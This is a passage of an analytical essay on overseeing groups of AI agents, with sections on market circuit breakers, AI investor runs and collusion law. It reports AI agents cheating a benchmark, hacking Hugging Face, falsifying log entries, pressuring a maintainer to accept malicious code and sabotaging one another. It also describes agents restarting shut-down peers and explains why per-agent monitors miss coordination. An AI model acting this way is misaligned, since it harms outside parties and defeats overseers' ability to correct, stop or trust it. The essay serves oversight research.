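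Improving a monitor helps only if the record it reads contains evidence of the harm. Suppose two agents each pick a digit from 0 to 9 at random, and harm occurs only if the digits match. A monitor that reads one agent's record and finds a 7 can only estimate the chance of harm at one in ten, the same as before it read the record. Even a perfect monitor couldn't do better from that record alone, but a simple program that compares both records would be right every time.

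Suppose harm requires two steps, taken by different agents against the same target. Among a thousand agents, 50 take the first step in a normal day's work and 50 others take the second, but only one pair shares a target. A monitor that flags both steps raises 100 alerts, 98 of them harmless, while one that ignores both steps misses the pair. In this example, no single record shows which two belong together, though real records usually contain some hint.

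When agents exchange messages, each agent's record keeps a copy, so a per-agent monitor has a fair chance of detecting the coordination. When agents respond to a shared trigger instead, each record contains much less evidence of it. In the purchasing example, each record contains a price alert followed by one sensible order, and the other forty-nine orders are in other agents' records.

### An espionage campaign

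In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude models to break into other organisations' systems (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

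One group controlled all the agents, and each part of the job looked harmless on its own. Anderson blames this for the failure of Anthropic's monitoring. The campaign is the closest real case to the example with the digits, though surely less extreme. Anthropic's investigators eventually identified and stopped it, so the company must have had enough evidence somewhere in its data.

### The Hugging Face breach

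No human directed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. Between July 8 and July 13, those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

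The incident began with one agent that was stuck on its task and left a request for help. Many others were stuck too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents wanted to pass by cheating, and hoped data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the test was scored. They believed the scorer would check their method as well as their answer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, which most of them already had, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

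The agents divided the work among themselves. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help the rest. Others refused to take part, and a few argued against particular tactics. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

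The breach is weak evidence of how well per-agent monitors work, because OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. It had also reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The breach is better evidence that agents can start coordinating without anyone planning it.

A per-agent monitor might have been enough to detect the attack. Agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company and probably had no permission, so individual records contained plain evidence of harm. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods to recognise this kind of behaviour. Wijk and colleagues could not check the estimate because their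 agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

Staff had also noticed parts of the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced it to agents communicating through the server but advised that the evaluation could continue. After the server failed on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. The leaders handling the failure did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. By then OpenAI had several pieces of evidence, but it seems to have treated each one separately.

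### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Between July 25 and 28, it carried out 122 test runs with seven models on two simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those runs.

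Anthropic's Mythos 5 went furthest, pressing the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. According to Anderson, Mythos 5 agents also coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts created by other agents. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, states that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm. OpenAI has reported that its own models reached the public internet during AISI tests, also with the filters off. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access in those tests, so the agents did not have to break out to reach it.

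AISI discovered the problem when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Unusual activity with login credentials triggered OpenAI's decisive alert on July 19, eight days after agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers. Both alarms monitored systems that many agents used. They could detect agents' actions without anyone having to pick the right record to read, though neither was designed to detect coordination.

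### When sensible members make a bad group

Incidents like these are hard to learn from because nobody can rerun them with one thing changed. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up small groups of language-model agents in fifteen situations and varied the agents' instructions and incentives.

In one, five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each may request between 2 and 8. If the requests add up to more than 20, the server reduces every allocation:

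allocation = request × (20 / total requests)²

If all five ask for 4, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the others stay at 4, the total is 24. That agent gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. Every agent therefore has a reason to ask for more, but if all five ask for 8, each gets only 2. Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, including one that told agents to put avoiding the reduction ahead of their own results. That instruction helped, but the group still exceeded the limit. A monitor reading one agent's record would find only requests within the permitted range.

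Another experiment passed a medical case along a line of five agents. The second recommended the correct treatment, and the third, playing a senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. One of the last two agents was supposed to audit the plan. When the instructions for those two included no comment on the doctor's standing, the group chose the correct treatment in all ten runs. When the instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, though possibly wrong, the group chose the wrong treatment in all ten runs.

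Huang and colleagues also found that a model that behaves well alone can behave badly in a team. OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received an ambiguous request directly. In four travel and trading set-ups, it played several roles in a chain, and the agents that could have asked for clarification never did, booking or buying on a guess instead. Huang and colleagues ran each set-up only three times, and GPT-4o is an old model, but the result is a reason to be cautious about approving agents based on individual tests.

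Huang and colleagues' explanations don't always fit their numbers. In a test with a false news story, seven agents searched popular sources, three checked specialist ones, and a summarising agent gave the verdict. The summariser wrongly accepted the story in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that it followed a mistaken majority, but in four of those six runs, their table shows more agents calling the story fake than true. A mistaken majority therefore can't fully explain the summariser's poor decisions.

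They conclude that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent such failures alone. The experiments above support this for safeguards written as instructions to the agents, which are mostly what the experiments varied. In the experiment closest to a test of monitoring, two agents tried to pass a secret number while a regulator agent read every message between them, and the two failed to pass it in all ten runs. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, so newer ones might do better.

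Anthropic ran larger trials with recent models. In one, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 trials. Groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Each agent in a failed group could point to good reasons for its vote.

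In another trial, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them and began to sabotage the others' work. Anthropic ran the trial 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 agents agreed a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. A per-agent monitor could have caught the sabotage, because it was in the saboteur's own record, but a safety test of a single agent would not have produced it.

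### Stopping each agent without stopping the group

The same gap affects the ability to shut agents down. An AI system is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown that corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible, as Anderson reports.

Suppose three agents keep a website running. Each stops immediately when its operator tells it to, and each restarts any other agent that has stopped responding, because that is part of keeping the site up. If the operator shuts them down one at a time, the remaining agents restart whichever one has just stopped. Yet each agent would pass a shutdown test if the operator tested it alone. Sending the order to all three at once would shut them down, but the operator has to know that there are three.

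Like the earlier proofs about safe agents that are unsafe together, the result doesn't show how common such groups are.

### How much does the group add?

Anthropic has some evidence that coordinated agents can achieve more than separate ones, which gives monitors a reason to worry about coordination. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, then compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

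About half of the group's finds were in parts of the code where the separate agents had no instructions to look, so the threefold difference per token is not a like-for-like comparison. Within the parts that both searched, Anthropic considered the two methods comparable. The group's rate there was still higher in rounded figures, at about five flaws per million tokens against three, but 21 is a small number to base a comparison on. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so an organisation that tested its agents separately would have learned little about which flaws the group would find.

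Searching for flaws also divides easily into separate jobs. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where one agent can discover what another needs and speed leaves defenders less time to respond. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents in the Hugging Face breach reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. They based this judgment on reading the records, without a comparison group.

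It is also unclear how readily bad behaviour spreads from agent to agent. According to Anderson, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found the risk easy to mitigate so far, but Anderson suspects that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. The Hugging Face records suggest that the message board may have done more to draw in agents already inclined to misbehave than to corrupt others. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but no more than about 6% of the tens of thousands launched ever reached the board, and most of those were already looking for a way to cheat.

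### Watching the whole population

The natural response is to monitor the agents together. A population-wide monitor would check for patterns that no single agent's record contains, such as many agents taking the same action within a few minutes, agents with unrelated tasks repeatedly contacting the same place, or unusual load on a shared system. OpenAI is moving partly in this direction and now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, as a reason to escalate an incident.

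False alarms are the main difficulty, because agents often act together for good reasons. Suppose each of a thousand agents has a 10% chance of contacting a certain server in any given minute. On average, 100 contact it, and if they act independently the standard deviation is 9.5. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at about 128, would go off by chance roughly twice a day. But if harmless shared events create a correlation of just 0.01 between any two agents' actions, the standard deviation rises to 31 and the alarm goes off about 260 times a day. Raising the threshold to 194 brings false alarms back down to about two a day, but some 90 extra agents could then act together in an average minute without setting off the alarm.

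False alarms are a worse problem when a monitor compares records with each other, because there are far more pairs than agents. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board form 719,400 pairs. If the monitor wrongly flagged one innocent pair in 10,000, it would produce about 72 false alarms. Comparing groups of three at the same error rate would produce far more, since there are 287 million possible groups.

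It is much easier to monitor the places where agents exchange messages. OpenAI estimates that one part of one server carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through that system, so a monitor there could have found most of the group without comparing any records. The monitor's rule could also have been simple, because those agents were not allowed to communicate at all. In other work, OpenAI trains agents to cooperate and gives them a channel to communicate. A monitor for those agents needs rules about which of them may talk to each other and about what.

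A false alarm also disrupts more work when it concerns a fleet of agents, because it can stop everything they were doing rather than a single job. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company eventually wants the most serious alerts to shut agents down automatically.

Reading the records together is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse some 1,300 records, about $300 each, and many of the records were millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception by the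 analysts but could not rule it out, and even an honest analyst may miss the same things as the agents it studies.

This was a detailed reconstruction after the fact, and a live monitor could work with much less detail. Counting connections to a server takes almost no compute. A monitor might sensibly use such counts to choose which records to read in full, although it would miss any group that kept its counts normal. The logs should come from systems that the agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records, all apparently small tests.

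OpenAI could at least have read every record, because it ran all the agents. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. They contrast it with federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and with open environments such as the public internet, where no authority is in charge. A population-wide monitor is harder to build under federated governance, and harder still in open environments, because no single organisation runs all the agents. If a thousand companies each run one agent and all the agents react to the same event, each company has a record of only one ordinary action.

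Sometimes the recipient has a better view than the companies running the agents. A supplier sees all thousand orders arrive, but not why the agents placed them. The companies could also pool counts of what their agents are doing, which would reveal less about their customers and their business than full records would. But somebody would have to collect the counts, and the companies would have to agree on what to count before they knew what the next incident would look like.

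Without such an arrangement, connecting evidence held by different companies can take days, as it did in the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face could see the intrusion and disclosed it publicly on July 16. OpenAI had the agents' records, including their discussions of the attack, and connected them to the breach on July 20.

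## Market circuit breakers when trading programs react alike

Stock exchanges can see from public prices when firms are all selling at once, so they don't need to pool the firms' records. The hard parts of designing a circuit breaker are choosing the price at which to stop trading and making sure that something has changed before trading restarts.

### How the halts work

The American market-wide circuit breaker stops share trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls far enough below its previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the US government's site for investors. If the index closed at 5,000, the next day's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close,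 only the 20% threshold applies.

A second rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, applies to each stock separately. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, describes it in its guide *Guardrails for Market Volatility*. The rule forbids trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies' shares and 10% for most smaller companies' shares. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange. The stock's main exchange can add five more minutes if buy and sell orders are still far out of balance. For large companies, the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day, when trading is heaviest.

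The market-wide rule measures how far prices have fallen since the day before, while the single-stock rule measures how fast one price is moving. A stock that loses 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, because that average is close to the price two and a half minutes earlier. The stock can lose 10% in ten minutes without a pause, and would have to fall about twice as fast to reach a 5% band. If programs sold every large stock at 1% a minute, no single-stock pause would trigger, but the market-wide halt would start after about seven minutes.

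These figures apply to the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. American exchanges are moving to 23-hour trading five days a week, according to The National's *US stock exchanges move to 23-hour trading, five days a week* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reports that regulators are revising some halt rules and adding temporary protections for the overnight hours.

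Market-wide trading halts date from the crash of October 19, 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. Many large investors were using a hedging strategy that required them to sell more futures (contracts to trade at a later date) as share prices fell. The same price drop therefore led all of them to sell, and each sale could push prices down further. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the official inquiry, the Brady Commission, thought this had accelerated the crash, though later studies questioned how much it mattered. The commission wanted trading in shares and futures to halt together because traders shut out of one market would move to the other.

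Single-stock trading pauses followed the stock market's sudden fall on May 6, 2010. According to the government web page *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, the first version paused trading in a stock that moved 10% or more in five minutes.

### Two assumptions behind a halt

Choosing a threshold from past prices assumes that traders will continue to differ as much as they did before. Suppose a day's price change is proportional to the gap between buy and sell orders, and a very large number of traders place slightly correlated orders. The standard deviation of the price change then grows with the square root of the correlation, so it doubles if the correlation quadruples.

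A modest increase in the standard deviation of daily price changes can make halts far more common. If daily changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, a 7% fall would practically never happen. With a standard deviation of 2%, it would happen about once in 17 years, and with 3%, two or three times a year. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the true frequencies would differ.

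Introducing the threshold can also change how people trade. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, warn that regulators who rely on price records from before a market had a breaker can badly underestimate how often it will trip. They may then set the threshold too close to ordinary prices.

The other assumption is that a pause helps. FINRA describes it as time for buyers and sellers to assess the situation. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists further arguments: a pause can interrupt panic, let traders withdraw or change their orders, and give information time to spread. It can also encourage trading by firms that profit from buying when others want to sell and selling when others want to buy. Opponents reply that if prices are falling because of real news, a halt only delays the fall.

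If the same programs react the same way when trading resumes, the benefit of a halt depends on why they are selling. A faulty program that will send bad orders for 20 minutes, whether or not the market is open, does less damage if trading stops for 15 of those minutes. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a similar case, in which the period of erroneous orders continues during the halt. Fewer of those orders reach the simulated market as a result, and the halt prevents large price swings.

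A program with a fixed number of shares to sell will sell them after the pause instead. A program that sells whenever the index is more than 5% below the previous close will resume selling when trading reopens, because the index will still be below that level. In both cases, prices recover only if new buyers arrive or somebody changes the program during the pause. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a person to notice a misbehaving program and switch it off, which may be the best reason to keep halts in an automated market.

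### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to trade before it begins. If enough of them do, prices move towards the threshold faster as they get closer, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain how this can happen even when every trader behaves sensibly.

In the 2017 draft's basic model, two groups of investors trade one stock and a safe bond over a single day. They disagree about how fast the company's dividend will grow, and one group becomes more pessimistic after bad news. Whichever group is more optimistic at the time borrows money to buy extra shares. If the price falls by a set percentage, the stock market closes for the rest of the day.

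While the market is open, optimists who have borrowed to buy shares can limit their losses by selling as the price falls. After the market closes they can't sell, and further bad news could leave them unable to repay. They therefore want to hold no shares bought with borrowed money at the close. The pessimists have to be willing to buy those shares, so the closing price must reflect the pessimists' view alone, even if they own only a small part of the market's wealth.

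Suppose the optimists think the stock is worth $100 and the pessimists think it is worth $90. In an ordinary market, the price is roughly the average, weighted by wealth. If the optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price is about $98, and the prospect of a halt can lower it by up to $8. If they own only 20%, the price is about $92, and the prospect of a halt can lower it by only up to $2. This is why the model produces the largest increase in volatility when the pessimists have little of the wealth.

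The optimists start to sell before the halt. They reduce their borrowing more as the price gets closer to the threshold, so each piece of bad news moves the price further than it otherwise would. The breaker hardly changes the chance of reaching the threshold within a given time when the price is far from it, but noticeably raises that chance when the price is near.

The effect in this model requires investors with different beliefs, so programs that react alike don't cause it. If all the investors had the same beliefs, nobody would trade or borrow, and closing the market would change nothing. But a published threshold can also prompt many traders to act at once. In one theory from Sifat and Mohamad's survey, less informed traders rush to trade at the same time because they expect a halt. Trading programs that follow the same rule about how close the index is to the 7% threshold could do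 this within moments of each other.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on trade records for S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey describes the results in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school. As the market approached the next threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading increased. This matches the model, but a market that has already fallen 5% is usually reacting to serious news, so some of this pattern would probably appear without a breaker.

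Other evidence is mixed. Sifat and Mohamad found that studies disagreed, partly because market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers had to study individual stocks or futures. Many early studies also used daily prices, which can't show what traders did in the minutes before a halt. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that the pull of upper price limits on individual stocks grew six-fold when the market index came within 3% of a market-wide threshold. The six-fold figure comes from a small group of stocks and from only one of several measures.

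Even if the effect is real, a halt may be worthwhile. In the 2017 model, a breaker makes very large price ranges within a day less likely, though it makes medium-sized ones more likely. Avoiding the very large ranges can prevent forced sales by investors who must cover their losses during the day. Breakers still make investors worse off overall in the draft, because its model starts from a market with no flaws for a halt to correct.

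The published version finds that a trading halt can raise or lower welfare. It blocks useful trades when investors trade mainly to share risk, but it can protect investors who trade mainly on mistaken beliefs from their own bets. Programs could fall into either group, so knowing that a market is automated isn't enough to tell whether it needs a breaker.

### What happened when markets halted

The best-known market-wide halts involved people and older trading programs, so they are evidence about halts but not about AI agents. The table's dates and thresholds come from Chen, Petukhov and Wang's 2017 draft and Vereckey's article.

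| Halt | First threshold | Next threshold | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 27, 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | Reached the next threshold in 24 minutes |
| China, January 4, 2016 | 5% | 7% | Reached the next threshold in 7 minutes |
| China, January 7, 2016 | 5% | 7% | Reached the next threshold; the session lasted 30 minutes in all |
| United States, March 2020 (four halts) | 7% | 13% | Never reached the next threshold |

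The 1997 thresholds were 350 and 550 points on the Dow Jones index, and the percentages are what those points amounted to that day. As an index rises, a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage of it, so a rule set in points gets stricter even if nobody changes it. Prices stabilised the day after the halt, and regulators later switched to wider thresholds based on percentage falls in the S&P 500.

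China introduced its breaker after a turbulent 2015, and it tripped on two of its first four trading days. The regulator suspended the rule on January 7. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that a market whose prices normally move a lot needs a wider threshold than the American one. China had chosen a tighter one. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed prices from adjusting to news and added to volatility. Individual investors dominate trading there, so evidently people can all rush to sell even without similar trading programs.

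In all three cases where prices reached the second threshold, that threshold was less than three percentage points beyond the first. The American thresholds in 2020 were six points apart. There are too few halts to show that the spacing made the difference, but a narrow gap leaves little room for buyers to return before traders start to fear the next halt.

The four American halts of March 2020 came within ten days, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold and thinks it would probably have coped without the halts. Li and Yao (2023), however, in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, conclude from detailed trading records that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but trading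 volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest.

This is some of the best evidence that buyers return after a pause, but it isn't conclusive. A market-wide halt stops every American stock at once, so researchers have no unhalted American stocks to compare on the same day. The buyers in 2020 may also have responded to the low prices, and might have come without a pause.

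### AI investors in a fund that can fail

Whether AI investors would all sell together is a separate question. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper first released in 2025, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested two kinds of AI program in a simulated run on an investment fund.

Fifty investors each own one share. Thirty of them decide separately whether to redeem the share, which means cashing it in now, or to keep it. The other twenty always keep theirs. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise the money, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives:

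payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

θ is the strength of the economy, which ranged from 0.4 to 1 in the experiments. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if everyone else stays but only 0.79 if the other 29 active investors redeem. Staying is the better choice as long as fewer than 20 others redeem, so it makes sense to redeem if everyone expects a run and to stay if everyone expects calm. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is always better, and when θ is above about 0.77, staying is better even if all the others redeem.

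#### Programs that learn from experience

The first kind of program used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. Each program keeps an estimate of what redeeming and staying pay at each level of θ. After every turn, it moves its estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. It usually chooses the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training continues. Anand and colleagues trained the thirty programs together for 500,000 turns and repeated the process 25 times.

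The programs all switched from redeeming to staying when θ was about 0.56. Anand and colleagues then made the fund risky. With probability θ, it paid investors who stayed the full amount; otherwise it defaulted and paid them nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, but the programs now all redeemed until θ reached about 0.85. They redeemed even though staying was the better choice regardless of what the others did.

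The cause is a learning pattern called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and all the programs stay, which pays 1.6 on average. Each default cuts a program's estimate of that payoff by a tenth, so five in a row lower it from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The chance of such a run is only about one in 3,000, but if all 25 levels of θ come up equally often, each program encounters θ = 0.8 about 20,000 times.

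Once its estimate drops below 1, the program redeems. It then rarely tries staying, so it has few chances to correct the mistake. Each redemption also lowers the value of staying for the other programs, which makes them more likely to redeem even though they never communicate. If the other 29 have all redeemed, staying at 0.8 is worth only about 1.05 on average, and a single default takes an estimate of 1.05 below 1.

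A short test could have missed the problem, because at θ = 0.8 the programs first learned to stay and only later drifted towards redeeming. They drifted sooner if they gave more weight to recent results. The problem also arose only when losses were severe. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the programs no longer redeemed at levels where staying was always better.

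#### Programs that reason about the problem

The second kind of program was a language model, a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. Anand and colleagues made a separate request to the model for each of the thirty investors, using the same description of the game and the lowest possible randomness setting. They ran three rounds.

The language-model investors redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and stayed invested when it was above the upper bound. Between those values, where the right choice depends on what the other investors do, they split, and the number who redeemed was hard to predict. The risk of default made almost no difference, because the language-model investors worked out the average payoff instead of learning from bad results.

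Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort the investors' written reasoning by what each investor expected the others to do. At θ = 0.55, some investors expected everyone to settle on the better outcome, so they stayed. Others redeemed because they expected a run, assumed each investor was equally likely to stay or redeem, or prepared for the worst. The description gave them no reason to prefer one expectation to another, so tiny numerical differences between executions of the model were enough to change its reasoning.

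The investors' reasoning converged when each received slightly different information about θ. Instead of seeing θ itself, each received a private signal that could be off by up to 0.05. An investor with a signal below 0.45 knows that θ is below 0.5 and redeems. An investor with a slightly higher signal knows that others may have signals that low and redeem, which makes redeeming more attractive. The same argument works downwards from high signals, where staying is always better. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, about 0.57 in this game.

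All thirty investors now expected the others to follow a cutoff. With θ at 0.55, sixteen redeemed and fourteen stayed, because some had received higher signals than others. Their shared way of deciding made the total number of redemptions more predictable. The Q-learning programs, by contrast, redeemed more than theory predicts with signals of this quality, although the differences between their signals kept some of them from joining the run.

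These results count against any general claim that AI agents herd. Thirty copies of one model with identical instructions disagreed when a run was possible, while simple learning programs withdrew together from a sound fund. A regulator would need to know how the programs in a market make decisions as well as how many firms use the same one. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a related Federal Reserve study, describes herding by AI agents that is optimal and can improve market discipline, but warns that it could still affect financial stability.

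But the disagreement among language models may not be a dependable safeguard. When Anand and colleagues described the same game abstractly, without mentioning a fund or money, fewer investors redeemed. A change of wording can therefore shift the whole group's behavior, and a widely used trading product might give all its agents the same wording. The experiment also tested only one model, now more than a year old, on a single decision, and gave it no chance to watch prices or learn from earlier rounds.

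In a later summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) suggest that circuit breakers may help limit such runs, but their experiments didn't include one. A pause alone would probably have little effect on the Q-learning programs, because their estimates, and so their choices, would be the same afterwards. It might affect the language models more if it came with new information, although the experiment with private signals suggests that the form of the information matters.

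### What the Bank of England is considering

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that AI agents could respond similarly to the same triggers and amplify price swings when a market is already under stress. She suggested exploring guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank has not adopted such a rule.

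Programs have long placed most orders, but usually within a narrow task that people set. In Anand and colleagues' summary, algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. An autonomous agent could devise the strategy itself, but according to Breeden, trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Past halts therefore offer some guidance on fast, automated trading and much less on agents that choose what to trade and why.

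The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on a simulated market. BIS's *Project Logos* describes a comparison of portfolio managers that run on language models with ones that follow fixed rules. The partners want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated, whether stress increases the correlation, and which interventions could change it. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

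### Halts and delays for other kinds of agent

Hammond and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers could inspire rules for AI agents, an idea that applies well beyond finance. Such rules could borrow two devices from markets, tiered halts that become stricter as some measure worsens and delays before each transaction takes effect.

A tiered halt needs a measure of the agents' combined behavior. Markets can use prices, but agents that place orders, file job requests or send messages have no common equivalent, so someone has to choose a different quantity for each kind of harm. That quantity also has to change early enough for a halt to limit the harm. In the simulation of fifty purchasing agents, a breaker that waited for visible losses acted after most of the buying was over.

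The tiers also have to suit the speed of the agents. Suppose a fleet's total spending doubles every minute, and an operator copies the market's thresholds, setting them at 7%, 13% and 20% of a budget. Spending goes from the first threshold to the last in about a minute and a half. If the first tier only sends a warning to a person, the last tier will probably trip before that person has read the warning. The American rule avoids this by stopping trading automatically at the first threshold, which gives people time to think.

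Somebody must also be able to stop all the agents at once. When a stock is paused, FINRA's rules stop it from trading on any exchange or in private deals between brokers, and the Brady Commission wanted futures to halt together with shares. AI agents can work through many companies' systems, and no single authority oversees them all, so if one platform halted them, some would move to another.

Stopping can do damage. A halted trader still owns the same shares, even if their value changes, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave them incomplete in both places. Agents that know about a threshold may also hurry to finish before it trips, much as the optimists in Chen and colleagues' model sell ahead of a halt. If a company tells its purchasing agents that ordering will stop once the fleet has spent $250,000, an agent with a useful order has a reason to place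 it early. Keeping the threshold secret would weaken that incentive but would also make planning harder for honest agents.

A random delay can spread out a first burst of requests just as it spreads out retries. If each of the 250 simultaneous requests in the earlier example waited a random time of up to ten seconds, they would arrive at about 25 a second. The server can handle 100 a second, so it would not be overloaded even if the agents also kept sending new requests at their long-run limit of 50 a second.

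Random delays don't protect a budget, because the agents still spend the same total. A fixed delay can protect it if somebody uses the time to add up the pending orders and cancel some. Without that check, a delay only postpones the harm, and ordinary orders have to wait too. An operator could make fewer ordinary orders wait by delaying only large or irreversible transactions, but agents could then split a large order into small ones.

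Restarting trading needs as much care as stopping it. If fifty agents receive the same alert, pause for fifteen minutes and read the same alert again, they will probably place the same orders. The single-stock rule lets an exchange extend a pause when orders are still badly out of balance. One proposal in Sifat and Mohamad's survey would replace continuous trading in a troubled market with periodic auctions, which collect orders and process them together. For AI agents, an operator could likewise collect the proposed actions during a pause, check their combined effect, and release only as many as the shared system can handle.

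## Bans on collusion when pricing programs need no agreement

The ban on price-fixing depends on how sellers arrived at their prices, whereas a circuit breaker trips when prices move far enough, whatever the cause. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", which include looser contacts, such as competitors telling each other what they plan to charge next month. Both systems generally let a company watch its rivals' public prices and adapt to them on its own. If one petrol station raises its price and the station opposite does the same, neither has broken the law, even if each owner expected the other to go along.

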